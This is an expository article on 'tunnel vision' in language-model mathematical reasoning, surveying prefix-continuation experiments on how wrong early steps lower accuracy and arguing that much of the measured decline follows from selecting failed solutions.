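# Tunnel vision in language-model reasoning: how wrong early steps lead to wrong answers

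## Step-by-step generation and what a wrong start is

Tunnel vision is a language model's tendency to stay on a path to a wrong answer after flawed early reasoning. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, solves a mathematics problem by writing out a solution piece by piece, and each piece builds on everything before it. The model sometimes corrects an early error, but often it continues from the error and reaches a wrong answer even though every later calculation is right.

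Researchers have studied this mostly on competition mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Most of their measurements come from open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, and few cover the strongest commercial systems.

### One token at a time

Models read and write text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. At each step the model takes in the question and all of its own output so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole solution $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ to a question $q$ is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, which Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, write in essentially this form:

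$$P(y \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability the model gives each token depends on all the earlier tokens, right or wrong. If token 40 is a wrong digit, that digit is part of the input for token 41 and every token after it.

In ordinary generation, a model also can't delete what it has written. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) calls this process "forward-only decoding" and describes it as fragile, because an early error can propagate and grow. A model can write "wait, that is wrong" and follow it with a better line, but the bad line stays in the input, and later tokens depend on both.

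A model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes before its final answer. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say that writing these steps helps because more tokens mean more computation and because the model can break a hard problem into manageable parts. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to write a long chain of thought, with checks and changes of approach, before answering. They usually do this with reinforcement learning that rewards the model when a program verifies that its final answer is correct. On difficult mathematics, the chain can run to 128,000 tokens.

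Two behaviors can help these models recover from a wrong start. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) calls them self-verification, in which the model evaluates the reasoning it has written, and self-refinement, in which it writes an alternative. Recovery requires both, because a model can find an error and still repeat it.

### Prefixes, continuation accuracy and recovery

Researchers measure how much harm a stretch of reasoning does by cutting a solution off partway and having the model finish it many times. The part they keep, called the prefix, is an "own prefix" if the same model wrote it unaided, and an "inserted prefix" if the experimenters wrote it, altered it, or took it from another model or another problem.

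Continuation accuracy, written $p(q, s)$ for question $q$ and prefix $s$, is the share of sampled continuations that end in the correct answer. With $N$ continuations giving answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and $a^*$ the correct answer,

$$p(q, s) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_n = a^*]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With an empty prefix this is just the model's ordinary accuracy on the question. Bachmann and colleagues call the same quantity the "potential" of a partial solution and point out its likeness to the value function of reinforcement learning, which scores how promising a given position is.

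Estimates of continuation accuracy are noisy. At a true value of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.06 with 64 continuations and about 0.13 with 16, so small differences on a single problem are unreliable. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for single tokens at which continuation accuracy drops sharply in solutions by seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 64 continuations at each token position they evaluated and counted a drop only if it exceeded 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors.

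In one of their cases, the wrong step was a single digit. Llama-3.1-8B had to factorise 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13, and add up the distinct primes. The model wrote 7 instead of 3, giving 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13. Multiplying these factors would have exposed the error, because their product is 2,548. Most continuations after the wrong 7 ended in a wrong answer, and the original solution gave 22 instead of 25.

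Recovery means reaching the correct answer despite a wrong prefix. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, continuation accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to redo its arithmetic. Ko and colleagues found at least one such drop in 358 solutions, and 32.4% of those still reached the correct answer.

That last figure probably overstates how often the models recover. Continuation accuracy before a token is the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. So a token that the model would write more than 99 times in 100 can lower the true value by about 0.01 at most. Yet Ko and colleagues report that between 9% and 48% of the drops, depending on the model, fall on such tokens. These drops are more likely sampling noise than real damage,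 so some of the solutions counted as recovering probably had no damage to recover from.

Two test sets recur in this research. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students. It has 30 problems a year, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from a larger collection of competition mathematics, and they are on average much easier than AIME problems.

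### A wrong start, worked through

Someone rolls a fair die four times. What is the chance of at least one six?

Suppose a solution opens with the remark that each roll has a 1/6 chance of a six, so four rolls give 1/6 added four times. The rest is faultless: the sum is 4/6, which reduces to 2/3. But the correct answer is not 2/3. The only way to get no six at all is to miss four times running, which has probability $(5/6)^4 = 625/1296$, so the chance of at least one six is 671/1296, or about 0.518. Adding the four chances goes wrong because it counts a sequence with two sixes twice. (2/3 is in fact the right answer to a neighbouring question, the average number of sixes in four rolls, which may be part of why the opening looks so reasonable.)

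*Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on multi-step tasks such as long multiplication and logic puzzles, distinguishes local errors from propagation errors. A step contains a local error if the model gets it wrong from correct inputs. It contains a propagation error if the model computes it correctly from a wrong input. In the dice solution, the decision to add is the local error, and every step after it contains a propagation error. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones in the study too.

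A model that rechecks its arithmetic here will find no error, since 4/6 does equal 2/3, and will become more confident in that answer. To find the mistake, it has to question the method, and the easiest way is to try the method on a case where the result would be absurd. With seven rolls, adding 1/6 each time gives 7/6, which is impossible because no probability exceeds 1. Writing out this test gives the model good reason to drop its opening line.

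### How much recovery is worth

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model of errors. It assumes that every step has the same independent chance of being right and that the language model never corrects itself, so one error ruins the solution. If each step is right with probability $p$, a solution of $t$ steps is right with probability $p^t$.

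With a 2% error rate per step, about 36% of 50-step solutions are correct ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). If we drop the second assumption and let the model repair four in five errors as they occur, the rate of unrepaired errors falls to 0.4% per step, and about 82% of solutions are correct ($0.996^{50} \approx 0.82$). The model makes as many mistakes as before but solves more than twice as many problems. The length at which half of all solutions fail rises from about 34 steps to about 173.

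The version without recovery has also been used to argue that language models must fail at long tasks. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, and give the usual arithmetic, in which a 1% error rate per token leaves only 37% of 100-token outputs free of error. They object that errors are neither uniform nor independent, since a small minority of tokens carries most of the risk and models routinely revise what they wrote earlier. The objection seems right, but their alternative formula has not been tested on data.

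*Faith and Fate* treats recovery more carefully, by allowing it at any later step instead of only at the moment of the error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a correct solution goes wrong at a given step, and $c$ the most generous estimate of the chance that a wrong one comes right. The probability $s_n$ of being correct after $n$ steps then satisfies

$$s_n \le (1 - \varepsilon - c)\, s_{n-1} + c$$

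and in the long run it cannot exceed $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon$ at 2%, a recovery chance of 8% per step puts that ceiling at 80%, while a recovery chance of 0.2% puts it at 9%. The paper expects $c$ to be tiny, because it has in mind a model that stumbles back onto the right value by luck. For a reasoning model that checks its work this is no longer a safe assumption, and $c$ becomes the number one would most like to know.

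An early error may also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this with a failure probability that grows with each step, $q_t \approx \bar{q}(1 + c_{\text{ctx}})^{t-1}$, where $\bar{q}$ is the failure rate when all earlier steps are correct and $c_{\text{ctx}}$ measures how strongly earlier errors affect later steps. If both parameters were 0.02, the failure rate would rise from 2% at the first step to about 5.3% at the fiftieth. The paper fits neither parameter to data, so the formula only illustrates the idea. Sinha and colleagues tested the basic point on a running-sum task. Accuracy on a late step fell as they planted more wrong answers in the earlier steps, though not for Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on.

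### Forerunners, and three names for one effect

A wrong start need not contain a false statement. Saparov and He (2022) showed this before reasoning models existed, in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. They gave GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT small logic puzzles about invented creatures, designed so that a program could check every step of the proof. Most individual steps were sound, and in the five-step puzzles 93.2% followed strictly from what came before. The models had trouble when several valid steps were available but only one led to the goal. In InstructGPT's failed proofs, the first departure from the correct path was most often a valid but unhelpful step.

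In one puzzle, the question was whether Alex is hot. InstructGPT correctly derived "Alex is a dumpus". The puzzle stated that no dumpus is hot, so the answer was one step away. The model instead used another true rule, that dumpuses are vumpuses, and kept going. Some steps later it used a rule that was not in the puzzle, returned to the fact it had started from, and answered that Alex is hot.

Saparov and He also found that the longer the model stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return. Some proofs did return, so even in 2022 the pattern was a strong tendency with exceptions. Adding worked examples that explored a dead end and backed out of it barely raised accuracy, from 0.545 to 0.55.

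*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can rely on a false claim that it would reject if asked about it separately. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given number is prime. Both models nearly always answered before giving a justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677, which is prime, is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9,677. When asked separately about the false claims in their wrong justifications, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so ignorance cannot account for those errors.

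Asking for the reasoning before the answer greatly reduced the error rates, but a false step in the reasoning could still lead to further errors. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it could refute on its own.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, has since measured snowballing in long factual answers, which may not behave like mathematics. In Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.08 to 1.71. Chakrabarti reads this as larger models snowballing faster, but the ratio rises largely because its denominator, the rate of unsupported claims after a supported one, fell from 0.74 to 0.29. Multiplying by the ratio gives a rate after an unsupported claim of roughly 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.50 in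 the largest. The larger models were therefore more reliable in both situations, although their rate of unsupported claims rose more after a previous one.

The current names date from 2025, when several groups began to start reasoning models from the openings of their own failed solutions and found that accuracy dropped. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* called the result the "Prefix Dominance Trap". Wen and colleagues called it "Tunnel Vision", and put the idea in its strongest form, that early tokens commit a model irreversibly to one line of thought. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, chose "Beginning Lock-in Effect", by analogy with path dependence, the idea that early choices narrow later ones. Their definition is the most careful of the three, because it includes good openings as well as bad ones and does not say that anything is irreversible. In the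 notation used above, with $\varnothing$ for an empty prefix, it reads

$$p(q, s_{\text{good}}) > p(q, \varnothing) > p(q, s_{\text{bad}})$$

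## How accuracy falls as the wrong beginning gets longer

Researchers now often run models from prefixes. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of what can distort such tests, calls this the standard tool for probing chains of thought.

### The truncate-and-continue test

The basic test runs as follows.

1. Sample several solutions to a question from the model and check their final answers.
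2. Pick a solution that ended in a wrong answer.
3. Keep its opening, up to a chosen length, and delete the rest.
4. Give the model the question and that opening, as if it had just written the opening itself, and sample a number of continuations.
5. Subtract the continuation accuracy from the model's accuracy on the same question with no prefix.

Over $M$ questions, the average drop is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[p(q_i,\varnothing)-p(q_i,s_i)\bigr]$$

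where $s_i$ is the opening of a failed solution to question $q_i$. If a model solves a question in 60% of its ordinary attempts, and 6 of 16 continuations from a failed opening are correct, the drop on that question is 60 − 37.5 = 22.5 percentage points. Repeating the test with longer and longer openings gives a curve of accuracy against prefix length.

An opening counts as wrong if the solution it came from ended in a wrong answer, even if nobody has found an error in the opening itself. This can be misleading. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* includes an example about a rhombus ABCD whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The question asks for the greatest number that is below BD² for every such rhombus, so the model has to find the lower limit of BD². In the failed opening, the model set up its equations correctly but then wrote that it needed the upper limit. It corrected this in the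 continuation, so that error did not cause the wrong answer. It answered 80 instead of 480 because it left out the condition that the other diagonal must also reach the hyperbola.

### How far accuracy falls

Wen and colleagues wanted to know why reasoning models gain so little from very long chains of thought. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on solutions written by its much larger R1 (a method called distillation). On AIME 2024, allowing more tokens for a single solution soon stopped improving the model's accuracy, but a majority vote over 64 separate solutions did far better. So the model could solve more problems than its single long attempts suggested, and the researchers suspected that those attempts often failed because of how they began.

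To check, they cut off failed solutions after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 tokens and sampled 16 continuations from each prefix. Accuracy fell as the prefix got longer, even though the model had plenty of tokens left to change course. They plotted the results without giving exact values, so the plot is better evidence that accuracy falls than of how much it falls.

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* measured how much a wrong beginning lowers accuracy in three reasoning models: two distilled DeepSeek models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team. For each model, the researchers sampled 32 solutions to every AIME 2024 question and chose ten questions that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They took one failed solution to each of the ten, kept its first 15% and sampled 16 continuations. Accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points in every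 model, and by 19.88 points in the 14-billion-parameter one.

They later had the 14-billion-parameter model continue from the first 30% of failed solutions, and only 28.75% of the continuations (46 of 160) were correct. When it continued from the first 15% of successful solutions, 74.38% were correct, so about a quarter of the attempts that began well still went wrong. The two runs used prefixes of different lengths and perhaps different questions, so the gap shows only roughly how much the opening matters.

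Sun and colleagues found a larger drop with a similar design. They took four successful and four failed solutions to each problem, again from distilled DeepSeek models, kept the first 15% of each and sampled eight continuations from it. They tested on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Openings from failed solutions lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and openings from successful ones raised it by up to 20.2. These are the extremes across several models and both test sets, so the typical effect was smaller.

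That 27.5-point drop is for the 14-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, so the two experiments measured the same model on the same contest at the same prefix length. Their results differ by more than 7 points, which is unsurprising with samples this small. Suppose the drop varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points. That figure is a guess, but it is plausible if some openings ruin a solution and others do no harm. An average over ten questions then has a standard error of about 9.5 points ($30/\sqrt{10}$), and sampling more continuations per question would barely reduce it. A measured drop of 19.88 points would be compatible with a true drop anywhere from almost zero to nearly 40 points.

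All three models in the smaller experiment showed similar drops, which strengthens the evidence. But all three groups of researchers used the same 30 AIME 2024 questions, so their results are less independent than they look.

The best-supported figure comes from an easier test set. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used 131 questions from MATH-500, with one failed solution to each. They cut each failed solution at every tenth of its length, from 10% to 90%, and sampled 32 continuations from each prefix. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Wen and colleagues. Before they trained it further, its accuracy on these questions fell from 50.3% with no prefix to 38.3% with the first 30% of a failed solution. With the first 30% of a successful solution, its accuracy was 70.3%.

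By the same rough estimate as before, 131 questions give a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a 12-point drop is hard to attribute to chance, though part of it comes from selecting solutions that failed. The questions aren't typical of the test set, because Kim and colleagues kept only those that each of the five models they compared had both solved and failed at least once in 32 attempts. That is why accuracy without a prefix was only 50.3%, compared with the model's 83.5% on MATH-500 as a whole. The drop is smaller than those on AIME despite the longer prefix, but the model and the questions both differ, and we can't tell from the data which difference explains it.

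A wrong beginning can also lower accuracy on questions that a model almost always answers correctly. While preparing training data, Kim and colleagues found 2,147 questions that the same model answered correctly in at least 121 of 128 attempts, but not in all of them. For each question, they took one of the failed solutions and looked for the prefix length that brought accuracy closest to 50%. Lengthening the prefix reliably produced openings with success rates between near-certainty and zero. The model would rarely write such an opening, but when it did, its accuracy on that question could fall to about 50%.

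### When the damage sets in

In all these experiments, a long stretch of a failed solution lowered accuracy, and a longer stretch lowered it more on average. All the models tested were open-weight and had at most 32 billion parameters. The experiments differ on how early accuracy starts to fall.

Several studies place it near the start. When Sun and colleagues varied the prefix length, accuracy changed sharply by 15% of the solution and levelled off at around 35%. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, cut failed solutions at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and looked at each one separately. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, on problems from the AMC, a contest easier than AIME. On AIME 2025 they used DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model with extensive reinforcement learning behind it. For each failed solution they calculated the relative drop,

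$$1 - \frac{p(q,s)}{p(q,\varnothing)}$$

and counted how many solutions passed a threshold of 25% or 75%. The counts rose with prefix length, and for most failed solutions a significant drop was already there at the first cut, after 20% of the text.

The lower threshold is easy to reach. On a question the model solves 40% of the time, a fall to 30% is enough, and with a few dozen continuations a fall of that size can happen by chance. The count of early drops therefore probably includes some solutions whose chance of reaching the right answer had not actually fallen.

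Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, finding that errors mostly occur in the later steps. For each of 500 questions, they took one correct and one incorrect solution by the same model and sampled 32 continuations from prefixes of increasing length. From four-token prefixes, the mathematics model Qwen-Math-7B-Instruct reached the right answer 85.7% of the time when the prefix came from a correct solution and 86.1% when it came from an incorrect one. The two rates stayed close up to token 16, then separated. For the other model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 54.2% with no prefix to 96.2% with the first 512 tokens of a correct solution, but fell substantially as prefixes from incorrect solutions got longer.

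Much of this conflict comes from what each group means by "early". Sixteen tokens is about twelve words, often less than a full sentence, and by that point a model has usually done little more than restate the problem. When Ji and colleagues sampled 1,000 solutions to each question, many began with exactly the same tokens. If a correct and an incorrect solution share their first four tokens, continuation accuracy after those tokens must be the same for both, which partly explains why the two accuracies are nearly equal at token 4.

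The models also write solutions of very different lengths, so an error at token 300 would be late in a short solution and very early in a long one. The models Ji and colleagues tested don't write the long chains of thought that reasoning models do, and 512 tokens were enough to bring Llama close to certainty. The first 15% of a 10,000-token chain of thought is 1,500 tokens, almost three times that length.

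If Wen and colleagues mean that "the first few tokens" are enough to lock a model in, the result counts against that strong claim. The first few tokens made hardly any difference in the two models that Ji and colleagues examined. The shortest prefix Wen and colleagues used was 100 tokens, too long to test the claim.

Measuring prefixes as percentages also makes errors look earlier than they would on a count of tokens, because failed solutions tend to be longer. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that most failures begin early. It also reports that failed solutions contain many more segments of reasoning than successful ones, and that most of the extra text comes after the reasoning has gone wrong. Each added step is plausible on its own and consistent with the original error. A fatal step at token 1,500 is 30% of the way into a 5,000-token solution,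 but only 10% of the way into a 15,000-token one.

Wang and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to each problem and found that, among solutions to the same problem, the longer ones were less often correct. In the examples they read, the long solutions typically contained an early critical mistake, such as a wrong approach or too much analysis of the problem's assumptions.

The most recent run of the test, from October 2026, suggests that accuracy falls later and more suddenly. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) collected failed solutions to AIME 2026 problems by Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, cut each solution at ten equally spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the solutions the paper plots, continuations from the early cuts have high accuracy, but accuracy then drops sharply and stays low.

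These are individual examples, so they can't establish where the break usually comes. Jeon and colleagues also counted the prefix toward the original token limit, so a later cut left the model fewer tokens to finish. Some of the low accuracy after late cuts may come from running out of tokens.

Accuracy can drop sharply in individual solutions even though the averaged results fall gradually. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 10% at a single step in each of ten solutions, and that step comes in the first tenth of one solution, the second tenth of another, and so on. Average accuracy then falls by 7 points with every tenth, although no single solution declines gradually. We therefore can't tell from a smooth average curve whether a model goes wrong gradually or at a single step.

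Probably both happen. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, about a third of the positions classed as ambiguous still had success rates between 0.3 and 0.6 after eight attempts, which doesn't fit the idea that every solution goes from safe to lost at one point. Eight attempts are too few to measure a success rate well, but Kim and colleagues also note that accuracy need not fall steadily as a failed prefix gets longer. The success rate of the Qwen3-4B solution fell, then climbed back to 0.80 after "But wait".

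On balance, the opening words seem to matter little. In long chains of thought on hard problems, the damage often seems to appear within the first fifth of the text, which can be a thousand tokens or more. The evidence for this early damage is weaker because it rests on small models, a lenient threshold in one study and a measure of length that makes errors in failed solutions look early.

### Solutions that come right late

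The experiments so far start from failed solutions. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, also looked at successful ones, to find out whether training could safely skip the later parts of a solution. For each MATH-500 problem, they had a model write one solution of up to 4,096 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. They cut the solution halfway and three quarters of the way through, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut.

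Among the Qwen2.5-Math-7B solutions that reached the correct answer, 16.9% still had a continuation accuracy below 80% at the halfway point, and 7.1% did at three quarters. The figures for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were slightly higher, at 18.9% and 8.6%. Hwang and Kim call this late recovery and conclude that it can happen but isn't the dominant pattern.

These percentages are shares of the correct solutions. For tunnel vision, it is more useful to know how many of the doubtful solutions, those with a continuation accuracy below 80%, ended correctly. The paper's other figures allow a rough estimate. At the halfway point, 73.4% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 500 solutions had a continuation accuracy of at least 80%, which leaves about 133 doubtful ones. The model solves about 82.5% of MATH-500, or about 412 problems, and 16.9% of those correct solutions, about 70, were doubtful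 at the halfway point. So roughly 70 of the 133 doubtful solutions, a little over half, ended correctly. At the three-quarter point, the same calculation gives about 29 of 89, or one in three.

The 16.9% is better read as an upper limit on real late recoveries than as a count of them, because a solution can have a continuation accuracy below 80% without having gone wrong. A solution at 75% counts as doubtful, but it will reach the right answer three times in four without changing its approach. On a hard question, a solution may have been below 80% from its first token and never have contained an error. The limit of 4,096 tokens may also have cut off some of the reasoning model's longest solutions, which had the most room for a late change of approach.

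Solutions that have clearly gone wrong seem to do worse. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a model keeping the first 75% of a solution to an AIME 2025 problem and rewriting the rest. If the reasoning was already flawed, the new ending typically follows a similar line and fails again, sometimes with a different wrong answer.

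## What the falling curve proves and what it does not

A model's accuracy falls as it continues from longer openings of its own failed solutions. Some of that fall would appear even in a model that recovered well from mistakes, because the researchers chose the solutions after seeing that they had failed.

### Why some decline is guaranteed

Let $V_t$ be the model's chance of reaching the correct answer given the question and the first $t$ tokens of a solution. Continuation accuracy estimates $V_t$. $V_0$ equals $p$, the model's ordinary accuracy on the question. Once the solution is finished, $V_t$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

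The average of $V$ over everything the model might write next equals its current value, so $V$ is what mathematicians call a martingale. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) prove in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that this holds for the chance of final success under any fixed way of continuing.

Across all of a model's solutions to a question, then, the average of $V_t$ stays at $p$ however long the prefix. Failed solutions are a biased sample of these. A solution with chance $V_t$ goes on to fail with probability $1-V_t$, so the sample contains too many solutions with a low chance. Weighting each solution by its probability of failing gives

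$$\mathbb{E}[V_t \mid \text{failure}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V_t(1-V_t)]}{1-p} = \frac{p-\mathbb{E}[V_t^2]}{1-p}$$

Only $\mathbb{E}[V_t^2]$ depends on $t$ in this expression, and it equals $p^2$ plus the variance of $V_t$. Each new token spreads out the chances of success without moving their average, so the variance can't shrink. The average chance among failures therefore can't rise as text is added, and it falls whenever the new text changes any solution's chance of success.

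Suppose a model solves a question half the time, and after 500 tokens half of its solutions have an 80% chance of succeeding and the other half have a 20% chance. Out of 100 solutions, 40 of the 50 in the better group succeed, and 10 of the 50 in the worse group do. The 50 failures consist of 10 from the better group and 40 from the worse one, so their average chance at token 500 was 32%. The 50 successes averaged 68%. A researcher who restarts the model from the failed openings will measure a drop of 18 points, even though a fifth of those openings had an 80% chance of success.

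The formula for failed solutions is derived from published results, not taken from the literature on tunnel vision. Bachmann and colleagues prove the corresponding result for solutions that end correctly, whose average chance of success can't fall as text is added. Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, give the general theorem that when only two states are possible, each new observation lowers, on average, the probability assigned to the false one. Here the observation is the next piece of text, and the false state for a solution that will fail is "this attempt will succeed". In an earlier paper with the same main title, Hart and Rinott (2020) remark that none of the colleagues they asked had known the result, which may help explain why researchers have read the falling curve as direct evidence of tunnel vision.

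The guarantee holds only on average. On AIME 2024, Bachmann and colleagues found that 15% to 45% of correct solutions, depending on the model, met their test for a steadily improving chance of success. In the rest, the chance dropped at times. It can also rise for a while in a solution that eventually fails.

### What is left to measure

For every model that sometimes fails a question, this curve starts at $p$ and ends at zero. Only its shape is free. The variance of $V_t$ can't exceed $p(1-p)$, a level it reaches when every solution is certain to succeed or certain to fail. Let $R_t$ be the variance as a share of that maximum, so that it runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Then

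$$\mathbb{E}[V_t \mid \text{failure}] = p(1-R_t), \qquad \mathbb{E}[V_t \mid \text{success}] = p + (1-p)R_t$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves exactly $R_t$, so the gap between the two curves measures how much of the outcome the text so far has settled. In the example, the gap is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

This considerably weakens two claims that researchers have based on such curves. If "good" and "bad" openings are those of solutions that later succeeded and failed, the inequality Sun and colleagues used to define lock-in holds on average for any model whose openings carry any information about the outcome. Wen and colleagues described the early commitment as irreversible, but a declining average among failures can't show that, because the sample excludes attempts in which the model made an early error and then repaired it.

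How early and how fast the curve falls is still informative, because the derivation does not determine either. It is consistent with a model whose outcomes are a third settled after 500 tokens and with one whose outcomes stay unsettled until token 5,000. Differences between models on the same questions are therefore informative too.

Kim and colleagues' results can be read this way. Given the first 30% of a solution, their model scored 32 points higher from successful openings than from failed ones, which suggests that about a third of the outcome was settled by then. After they trained the model on failed openings, the gap fell to about 19 points, with 65.5% accuracy from successful openings and 46.9% from failed ones. They describe the smaller benefit from good openings as a mild trade-off for better recovery from bad ones. Under the derivation, these are largely the same change, because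 both good and bad openings have less effect when less of the outcome is settled at the 30% mark.

The measured rise was 20 points and the drop was 12, which doesn't fit the formula perfectly. Because the untrained model solved these questions about half the time without a prefix, the rise and drop should be about equal, unless the outcome tends to be settled earlier on harder questions. With 131 questions, chance could explain some of the difference, but the experiment also doesn't fully meet the conditions under which the formula is exact.

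### When the guarantee holds

The derivation requires a cut position that doesn't depend on text the model has yet to write. Wen and colleagues cut at fixed token counts, so the derivation applies to their design almost directly. A cut at 15% or 30% of a solution depends on the solution's final length. With such cuts, the average must still get from $p$ to zero, but it need not fall at every step.

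The continuations also need the same sampling settings as the original solutions, including the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. The total token limit must match too, so a continuation from a 4,000-token prefix gets 4,000 fewer tokens than a fresh attempt. Zhou and colleagues gave their continuations only the remaining tokens. If every continuation gets the full limit, long prefixes have an advantage that the original solutions lacked. This raises accuracy after both good and bad openings, which makes the drop look smaller and the rise look larger. The mismatch in Kim and colleagues' figures is in this direction, though that doesn't establish its cause.

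Finally, the inequality is guaranteed only if the researchers selected the solutions by outcome alone. Hart and Rinott warn that it can reverse for someone who knows more than which of the two states is true. For example, if researchers keep only failed solutions whose first error comes after token 2,000, those solutions probably began better than average, so their chance of success may well rise for the first 2,000 tokens.

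### Difficulty, budget and single solutions

Failures come disproportionately from hard questions, and this alone can produce a drop in accuracy. Suppose a model solves one question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and attempts each 100 times. Its overall accuracy is 50%, and of its 100 failures, 10 are on the easy question and 90 on the hard one. If researchers pool these failures and restart the model from prefixes of length zero, accuracy will be 18%, which is 32 points lower even though the model has seen none of the failed text. The formula for the average drop given earlier avoids this problem by subtracting each question's own accuracy.

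Many failures happen because the problem is too hard for the model. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied failed solutions to hard mathematics problems by Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They divided each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens and sampled 8 or 16 continuations from the start and from points along the way. In more than half of the failed solutions, the success rate was at most 10% at every point they checked, including the start. A wrong early step can't explain those failures, because the model had little chance of success before it wrote anything.

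Some of the remaining failures still had a reasonable chance of success at the last point checked. In the others, the chance fell to 10% or below partway through the solution and stayed there. The median point at which this happened was 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger.

That seems much later than the early damage that Wang and colleagues reported, but they looked for the first substantial loss, while Subhnil and colleagues looked for the point after which almost no chance of success was left. In most of the second group's cases, the chance was already low just before that point, which suggests that much of it had been lost earlier. Their method also makes the point appear later, because a single success in eight continuations was enough to count the solution as still recoverable up to there. A prefix with a true chance of 5% has about a one-in-three probability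 of producing at least one success in eight continuations.

The token limit can distort results in either direction. When the prefix and continuation share a limit, late cuts can leave too little room to finish, as in the AIME 2026 test. A small fixed limit for each continuation favours late cuts, because less work remains. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut saw what looked like sudden breakthroughs midway through solutions by Ministral-3 3B, a small reasoning model, when each continuation had 1,024 tokens for reasoning. With 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens, so the apparent breakthroughs were the points where the rest of the solution became short enough to fit within the smaller limit.

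Plots of accuracy against reasoning length show a related effect. Easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, so the solutions still running at a high token count are mostly on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues stopped solutions every 512 tokens and made the model answer immediately. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the unfinished solutions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell by 8.3 points. Solutions that kept going improved accuracy by 8.5 points, but the loss of finished solutions from the group lowered it by 16.8. They found a similar pattern in most of the settings they tried, across six models of up to 8 billion parameters. A negative correlation between length and accuracy is therefore weak evidence that long reasoning goes wrong, at least when the data combine different problems.

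Testing one failed solution per problem can give a fair average over many problems, but it can't show whether that failure is typical of its problem. In the 80/20 example, one failed opening in five has an 80% chance of success, and a researcher who drew that one would find an improvement. A single solution also can't show whether failures on a problem share one bad opening or go wrong in different places.

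### Continuing against starting again

A natural way to test whether an opening does harm is to compare continuing from it with restarting, which keeps none of the text. If the test is meant to show whether the opening was worth writing, the restart should get as many tokens as the opening and continuation combined. But a model deciding partway through whether to start over has already used the opening's tokens, so both options should get only the tokens that remain. Wang and colleagues compared continuing from failed solutions with solving from scratch, but they didn't match the token budgets.

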